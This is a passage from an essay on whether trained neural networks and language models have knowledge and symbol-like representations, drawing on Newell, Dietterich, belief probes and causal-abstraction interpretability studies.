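The sonar network even supports the opposite view. Its designers chose the inputs and the two possible answers, but the learning procedure produced an internal code that they had not chosen and could not name. If the knowledge were only the designers', they should have been able to say what it was.

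Verschure's third example was a network of eight units that stored three patterns, one for each of Donald Duck's nephews. He analysed the weights mathematically and recovered exactly those three patterns. But the patterns he had chosen were orthogonal (their dot products were zero), like the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the earlier network. If a network stores non-orthogonal patterns by simply adding them up, the same analysis generally gives mixtures of them instead.

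It is harder to argue that the knowledge belongs to the designers in the case of large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Their designers decide how to cut text into pieces, but do not supply units for vowels, verbs or capital cities. Even if the models got their knowledge from the people who wrote the text, they could still have it themselves, just as a student who learns phonetics from a textbook gets the categories from other people and still knows phonetics.

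### Dietterich's test

If knowledge is a fact about a system, we should be able to tell when the system has acquired some. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich calls a system *predictable at the knowledge level* if we can predict its behaviour from the principle of rationality. He says it *learns at the knowledge level* if the description of what it knows has to change over time.

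For the second definition, Dietterich imagines that the system has unlimited time and memory before each action. Otherwise, any program that became faster would seem to know more. His three main examples each give a different result.

| Program | Predictable at the knowledge level? | Learns at the knowledge level? |
|---|---|---|
| One that works out a shortcut for a problem it can already solve | Yes | No |
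| A Prolog database that accepts new facts | Yes | Yes |
| ID3, which learns categories from examples | No | Yes |

One program decides whether an object can safely stand on another. It starts with a slow proof and finds a quick rule, such as comparing the objects' weights. With unlimited time it would have given the same answers without the rule, so it has learned only at the symbol level. A Prolog database contains the rule that all men are mortal. When someone adds that Homer is a man, the database can conclude that Homer is mortal, which it could not have concluded before with any amount of computing.

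Suppose someone trains ID3 on a small red square labelled "pretty" and a large black square labelled "ugly". ID3 then classifies red things as pretty and black things as ugly. A rule based on size would fit the examples just as well, but it would classify a large red square as ugly. To predict ID3's answer, one has to look at the symbol level to find out how it chooses between rules that fit equally well.

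Like ID3, a neural network in training changes what it knows in ways an observer cannot predict from the examples and the principle of rationality alone. The earlier network with four weights stored two associations, but it also answered (1, 0) with (4, 3). Neither association implies that answer, which follows from the network's linear construction. Once training has stopped, an observer may be able to ascribe a rule that predicts the network well, but only after seeing some of its answers or looking inside it.

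If an engineer moves the finished network to a faster chip, or removes weights that never affect an answer, its knowledge stays the same. In Newell's terms, only access to that knowledge has improved. The case is less clear when a language model solves a problem after working through more steps. By Dietterich's standard, the model already knew the solution if the procedures it had would have reached it given enough time. Extra time does not help a network that makes one fixed pass through its layers, so the result depends on whether the system being tested includes the procedure that lets the network write out steps and read them back.

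Dietterich saw that whether a system gains knowledge can depend on where its boundary is drawn. LEX, a program that solved calculus problems, learned which methods to try first. The whole program only became faster, since it could already solve every solvable problem by a long search. The part that recommended methods did gain knowledge, because at first it could not recommend any. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a conversation, but the model together with the conversation behaves like the Prolog database, because its answers can change once someone writes that Homer is a man.

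Under this test, whether a system learns is a fact about the system once somebody has drawn its boundary, but more than one description of its knowledge and goals can fit its behaviour. Dietterich gives the example of an agent named Garfield who empties the refrigerator. Garfield may want food, or he may believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he eats what is inside. Both accounts make his behaviour rational. Observers reject the second because it conflicts with their own knowledge of the world, so every ascription depends partly on the interpreter. More observations usually help. If Garfield also walks across the room to eat a plate of lasagne, the fear of an explosion no longer explains his behaviour.

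### Do language models fit such descriptions?

People often take the intentional stance toward language models, for instance when they say a model knows a programming language or is trying to fix a bug. Whether the stance works well enough to support Newell's or Dennett's view depends on how stable the ascribed beliefs and goals are.

Predictive success alone is not enough, as we can see from the debate over Centaur, a language model further trained on about 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models for each task. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that it is a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that it could learn data no human mind would produce, such as better memory for long lists than for short ones. Centaur rules out very little behaviour,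 unlike a theory that ascribes knowledge and goals.

Dennett's measure leads to a similar conclusion. Orr and colleagues put Centaur at 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and the choices at no more than 5 bits each, which makes the model about 22,000 times longer than a plain list of the choices it describes. That comparison is harsh, since most of the parameters come from earlier training on general text and serve many other purposes. Still, Centaur's success does not show that its predictions rest on the kind of short description the intentional stance offers, in terms of beliefs and desires.

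Tests of belief in language models have mostly examined the models' internal activity. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann studied *probes*, small classifiers that use a network's activity to predict whether it treats a sentence as true. Probes that worked on plain statements failed on simple negations of those statements, so they had probably detected something other than belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for an internal state to count as representing belief. It should be accurate where the model is in a position to know, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its answers.

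Dennett could accept the first three as signs of a good pattern. The fourth goes beyond what he requires, because a pattern in behaviour can be real without any single internal state behind it. The fourth fits Newell's view better, since he expected a lower level to carry out what the knowledge level describes.

David Chalmers went further in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting a program to run. He challenged them to do *thought logging*, which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes as they change. Newell argued that nobody can write down everything an agent knows, so a log could at best contain the relevant attitudes, meaning the beliefs and goals that bear on what the system is doing at the time.

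In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how far models use their abilities towards a goal they have been given, which is close to the principle of rationality. The researchers used smaller tasks to estimate each model's abilities, then worked out how well it should do on a larger task if it used them fully. For example, a model might measure a length several times when that is its whole job, but only once when the measurement is a step in a longer job. It has the ability and the goal, but doesn't fully use the ability to pursue the goal.

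They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, differed from its task performance, and changed only moderately when the prompt urged it to try harder. The consistency is good evidence for Newell's claim that fitting the knowledge level is a property of the system and a matter of degree. But the experimenters supplied the goals, so the result does not show that the models had stable goals of their own. It also describes the models of early 2025, and later ones may come closer to full goal-directedness.

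### What behaviour could settle

The four answers lead to somewhat different expectations.

| Answer | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Newell | One stable set of knowledge and goals predicts a network in new situations, and limits on time and memory explain the exceptions |
| Dennett | Such a set predicts well even for networks that work in entirely different ways inside |
| Clancey | A set that predicts well in one environment fails in another, although the network has not changed |
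| Pineda | Predictions depend on a convention for reading the outputs, and another convention would do as well |

The results so far are mixed. Clancey's account seems to fit better when a model answers two wordings of a question differently, because the belief seems to belong to the model and the prompt together. Newell's seems to fit better when a model pursues goals consistently across tasks.

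Pineda's answer works well for a machine that only prints marks, since eight 1s on a tape can mean seven or eight and nothing in the machine determines which. The answer works less well for a network that steers a car, because the car still turns left even if people agree to read the network's signal for "left" as "right". Pineda could reply that the turn means nothing to the network, but no behaviour could show whether he was right.

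No behavioural result can show whether a system understands or is conscious. People who disagree about Searle's Chinese Room already agree on what the room would do. Behaviour alone also cannot show whether Newell or Dennett is right where both predict the same actions, because they disagree about whether the knowledge level needs a symbol system beneath it.

A system's behaviour also does not determine how it stores its knowledge. By Newell's definition, the four-weight network and the sum-and-difference program have exactly the same knowledge, although only the network stores its associations in shared weights.

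## Do trained networks contain a symbol level?

Finding out whether a network has a symbol level requires looking inside it. The program that runs a network on a laptop has a symbol level even when the network is untrained and gives random answers. It is harder to tell whether training also produces a symbol-like organisation in the network's own activity, with states that work as variables for things like a word or the subject of a sentence.

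### What would count as a symbol

In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that neural networks were symbol systems. They counted any pattern that stands for something as a symbol, whether it is a word in a computer's memory or a pattern of activity in a network. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau objected in 1994 that this definition left the term with very little content. In Newell and Simon's theory, a symbol gives the system access to a structure stored elsewhere, as a memory address gives access to a list. The patterns in most networks of the time did not do this.

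Pomerleau had built a network that steered a van. It turned a camera image into a steering direction through a few middle units. A pattern in those units might stand for a road that bends left, and it would make a left turn more likely. Such a pattern was a symbol by Vera and Simon's standard, but it failed Touretzky and Pomerleau's because nothing in the network used it to look up anything about bends.

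The stricter standard is more useful. If every meaningful pattern is a symbol, any successful network confirms that intelligence requires a symbol system, but Newell and Simon meant that claim to be one that evidence could refute. A network can also meet the stricter standard in part. It might have a state that stands for a role, such as "the item that came first", whatever the item is, and later layers might respond to that state. The network might do this without using the state to fetch the item from somewhere else.

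### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers test for such states with *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes the inner workings of a complicated one. They propose a symbolic program and look for the part of the network's activity that corresponds to each of its variables. They then run the network on two inputs and copy the activity for one variable from one run into the other. If the network's output matches what the program would produce after the same swap, the program passes for that pair of inputs. The share of swaps it passes is its *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network.

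Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the idea with a tiny network that computes "and". The symbolic program has one variable for each input and answers "true" if both are true. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and copies in the first variable from a run on (1, 1). The program then has two true variables, so its answer changes to "true".

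| What the researcher copies | h₁ and h₂ afterwards | Sum | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.34, 0.94 | 0.60 | False | False |
| The first hidden unit | 0.60, 0.94 | 1.54 | False | True |
| The first direction, after undoing the rotation | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | True | True |

Copying the first unit fails because the hidden layer rotates its input by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two inputs. If the researcher rotates the activity back, the first axis carries only the first input, and the swap works. The network therefore contains the program's variables, but each is spread across both units.

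In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues find it by *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation step by step so that as many swaps as possible give the program's answer.

They applied the method to a network that is given two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Duck, duck, otter, otter gets a "yes", and so does duck, otter, bat, trout. Duck, otter, bat, bat gets a "no". The network solved the task perfectly, even with objects that were not in its training data. The table gives the results for its first layer, where guessing would score about 0.50.

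| Variables in the proposed program | Best learned directions | Best groups of whole units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Which object came first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A search limited to groups of units would have missed the structure. These scores come from the same swaps that Geiger and colleagues used to fit the rotation, so they measure how well a rotation can fit those swaps but don't test how well it works on new cases.

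They also checked whether the variable for the left pair merely recorded which objects were in it. It did not, since they could not extract the first object's identity from it. They ran the same check on BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. There, a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", passed every swap but split almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. A variable can therefore pass the swap test even when the network stores only the information needed to work out its value.

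### Variables in a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a vector for each, which successive layers update. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. A head compares a query at one position with keys at the others, and copies values from the positions that match best. Because keys and values are separate, a head can find a token by one property and copy a different property from it.

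Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama3-70B. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. For example, after "otter lamp otter" and "bread cloud bread", it should complete "river spoon" with "river". They called this pattern ABA, because the last word repeats the first. In the ABB pattern, the last word repeats the second. They picked the words at random, so associations between words could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

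They identified three kinds of attention head that together solve the problem.

| Kind of head | Layers | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Finds the earlier copy of a repeated word and records its place | Marks the second "otter" as a repeat of the first item |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | Predicts the next role from the roles in the examples | Predicts another repeat of the first item |
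| Retrieval | Late | Finds the word in the predicted role and copies it | Fetches "river" |

To test the early heads, they compared examples such as "otter lamp otter" and "lamp otter otter". Both end in "otter", but it repeats the first word in one example and the second word in the other. Copying the heads' output at that final word from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer for the other rule. To test the late heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the incomplete example, and the model's preferred answer changed with the words.

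When they removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability collapsed only after nearly all the heads were gone. The middle heads also had little in common with ordinary induction heads, which repeat whatever followed the same word earlier in the text, so the model was not simply continuing a sequence it had already seen there.

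The retrieval heads come close to what Touretzky and Pomerleau found missing. A state that stands for a role leads to a word stored at another position, and if that word changes, the same state leads to the new one. Yang and colleagues compare this to following a pointer in a computer. But in this task the pointers reach only positions in the current text, whereas Newell and Simon required that a symbol be able to designate any expression. The roles are also not fully abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads retain traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

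### Building the circuit and training it

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Paul Smolensky and others designed a language of if–then rules and a compiler that turns programs in this language into the weights of a transformer. As with Touretzky and Hinton's production system, the result does not show what training would produce.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the same kind of pattern, with one example in each prompt. The trained networks had symbol abstraction heads, but neither of the other two kinds. They kept the two words of the incomplete example in separate directions. They rotated those directions for one rule but not for the other, so that the correct word ended up in the direction that determines the output. Networks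 can therefore share the first half of the mechanism but complete the task differently.

Li and Webb measured how much a network relied on an abstract role by trying to change that role. They averaged the activity at the last word of the example over many ABA prompts and did the same for ABB prompts. They then took a new prompt, subtracted one average and added the other. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the other rule's answer.

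The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was near 0 with 200 training examples, and those networks also failed on new examples. With 100,000 or more examples, it was 100%. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, the rate was 5% when the training data contained two rules and 95% with ten.

The transformer's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features that seem useful for handling symbols, such as the separation of keys from values, and the average flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. They then removed attention altogether and trained a plain multilayer network, which is closer to the networks of the 1980s. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although the network took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy.

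This is strong evidence that networks can learn an abstract variable without special machinery, though weaker evidence that they become symbol systems. The flip rate shows that a network has a movable state for the rule, but not that the state gives access to anything. A plain network that always receives five words, each at its own set of inputs, may not need to look anything up, and Li and Webb leave open how it implements the variable.

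### Sentence structure inside a vector

A pattern of three words has much less structure than a sentence. McCoy and colleagues looked for richer structures by supposing that networks use something like tensor product binding, which combines each item, or filler, with a role. They chose the roles, fitted an equation that builds a vector from fillers and roles, and replaced the network's vectors with the equation's.

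The method's successes are informative because it can fail. For a network that reverses lists of letters, an equation based on each letter's position counted from both ends of the list reproduced almost every answer. An equation based only on position counted from the left did badly, even though that is a reasonable way to describe a list.

McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They edited its vectors by subtracting the code for a word in one role and adding the code for the same word in another role. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Averaged across 31 types of edit, 90.3% of edits had the intended effect.

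Editing the vector at a word's own position was usually enough to replace that word with another, but changing a word's role required editing vectors at many positions. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity fairly locally and sentence structure in a more distributed way.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a network has a separate code for every pairing, such as one for "polite economists" and another for "polite tourists". They fitted the equation without certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and then used it to predict them. If each pairing had its own unrelated code, the equation could at best match the missing letters to the missing places at random, which would be right one time in six with three pairings missing. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS a notable exception.

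The codes therefore have parts that combine by a rule, which is much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. But networks often fail to use familiar words in new positions. In one line of experiments, a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular codes only for combinations that appeared in its training data. If so, having regular codes for familiar sentences does not guarantee that the network can handle related ones, and that guarantee was the point of the systematicity argument.

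McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them, which was also Smolensky's position in 1988. Part of their evidence is that about one edit in ten failed, but that alone proves little, since they may have chosen slightly wrong roles. Their more interesting evidence comes from a separate network, which they trained to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS had produced for the full stop at its end. It succeeded 71% of the time with the real vectors and 96% with the equation's imitations. They infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure, which the equation cleans up. But the part that hinders reconstruction may be information that GPT-OSS uses for something else. The result shows that the vectors contain more than the symbolic structure, but not whether the rest is error.

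### When the mapping does the work

All these tests need a mapping between the network's activity and the variables of a symbolic program, and a mapping that is too flexible can contain the program even if the network doesn't. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a mapping of unrestricted form can align any network with any algorithm for the task it solves, under certain conditions. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and for each possible answer, some activity in that layer must lead to it. The network must also have enough units to hold the algorithm's variables, and its possible inputs must be ones that could in principle be listed, as texts can. Ordinary networks come close to meeting these conditions.

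A codebook shows how this can happen. Suppose someone lists every hidden state the network can reach. Next to each state they write the values the algorithm's variables would have, and a serial number to keep the entries distinct. To swap a variable's value, they look up the present state, change its entry, and use the book in reverse to find a state that fits the new entry. They are free to choose that state, so they can pick one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Every swap then succeeds because the book contains the algorithm.

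Chalmers's theory of implementation requires a separate physical part for each variable, which would exclude the codebook. But this requirement would also exclude the rotated network for "and", where the variables are plainly present, so a good test has to allow rotations and still exclude codebooks.

Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network and repeated the test with pairs of objects. A rotation had found the variables in the first layer but not by the third, while the more flexible mapping found them in every layer. It even reached more than 80% on an untrained network.

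They also tested the Pythia family of language models on sentences such as one in which Ana and Ben find a map and Ben gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or second person named. A flexible mapping aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, including two sizes that never learn the task.

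By Newell's standard, a level is real only if some systems lack it, so a symbol level that every network has, including untrained ones, does not qualify. Anyone using causal abstraction must therefore restrict the mapping in one of several ways.

Researchers usually choose rotations or other linear mappings. Each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so it can directly use any variable that a linear mapping can find. It may not be able to directly use a variable that only an eight-layer mapping can find. The experiments give this choice some support. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the eight-layer mapping fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, while the linear mapping's fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour linear mappings for this reason, but could not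 justify the preference formally. Other researchers have found that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear test would miss. Geiger and colleagues had also found that a rotation could score above chance on an untrained network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

A second safeguard is to test the mapping on cases not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their flexible mapping with some names and tested it with others, its accuracy was low, as one would expect of a codebook with no entries for the new names. McCoy and colleagues used this safeguard when they tested on missing pairings, as did Li and Webb when they measured the flip rate with new combinations of words.

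Some tests avoid the problem by not fitting a mapping. Yang and colleagues copied the activity of heads unchanged from one prompt to another, and Li and Webb used only the difference between two averages. The theorem is no reason to doubt these results. They are narrower than a full alignment, since they show that a network has and uses a certain variable, not that a particular program describes everything the network does. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had already found that several algorithms can fit the same network.

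With these restrictions, the evidence suggests that several networks have learned approximately abstract variables on fairly simple tasks. It does not yet show that any of them has a complete symbol level in Newell's sense, with its own full set of laws.

### Symbols in the problem or in the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues use symbols to describe the problem and treat networks as the mechanism that solves it. This lets us accept the success of networks without deciding what is inside them. For instance, the rules of a programming language define what a program should do, so anything that learns to predict programs has to approximate those rules, however it works inside.

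They support this by comparing networks with people on the abilities that once seemed to require symbols. About 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 produced had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Knowledge of the world interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. On some tasks, networks trained on many small problems match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do, because people, like the networks, do not follow the rules perfectly.

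These results weaken one argument for symbols in the mind, that nothing else could produce such behaviour. They do not show that the mind, or even a network, lacks symbols. McCoy and colleagues make this criticism, arguing that symbols matter in a network's internal processing as well as in its training. The two groups overlap, since Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, who helped find symbol-like mechanisms inside networks, are also two of the proposal's five authors. Griffiths and colleagues expected the truth to lie between a traditional symbol system and no symbols at all, and called for research on the mechanisms.

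Symbolic training data may explain where a network's regular behaviour came from, but not what in the mechanism sustains it, which is what defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn want to know. People also learn language from far less data than networks do. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person needs 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Given this difference, people and models may well reach similar behaviour by different mechanisms.

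### What ability leaves open

Critics of connectionism used to base their case on what networks could not do. Bowers (2017) argued in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* that networks without symbols would fail whenever a task went beyond their training examples. He cited an experiment in which networks learned to find routes on one map but could not apply the skill to the London Underground until their designers added a separate memory with addresses. Pineda's doubts about syntax were of the same kind.

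These claims are now out of date. In McCoy and colleagues' August 2026 tests, GPT-OSS turned long active sentences into passive ones with 94% accuracy, and it was even more accurate at changing tenses and forming questions. Keller and Eisenmann (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026) note that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved since.

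Bowers may still have been partly right about the remedy. The architecture behind these successes can use information at one position to select information at another, which Griffiths and colleagues compare to addressing memory in a computer. Li and Webb showed with a plain network that a simple task with fixed-length inputs does not require this mechanism, but nobody has shown that a large language model's abilities don't require it.

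Success on a task does not show that a network contains symbols either. Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. These networks were almost perfect on new examples of the same kind, but their flip rate was near 0, compared with 98% for networks whose training words could take either role. The networks with restricted roles could rely on which role each word had filled in training. Those trained with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles.

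Even a single network can change its mechanism while its answers stay the same, so a test of ability would not detect the change. Some networks with small vocabularies first solved the pattern task with a flip rate of 5% or less. When Li and Webb kept training them long after their accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply.
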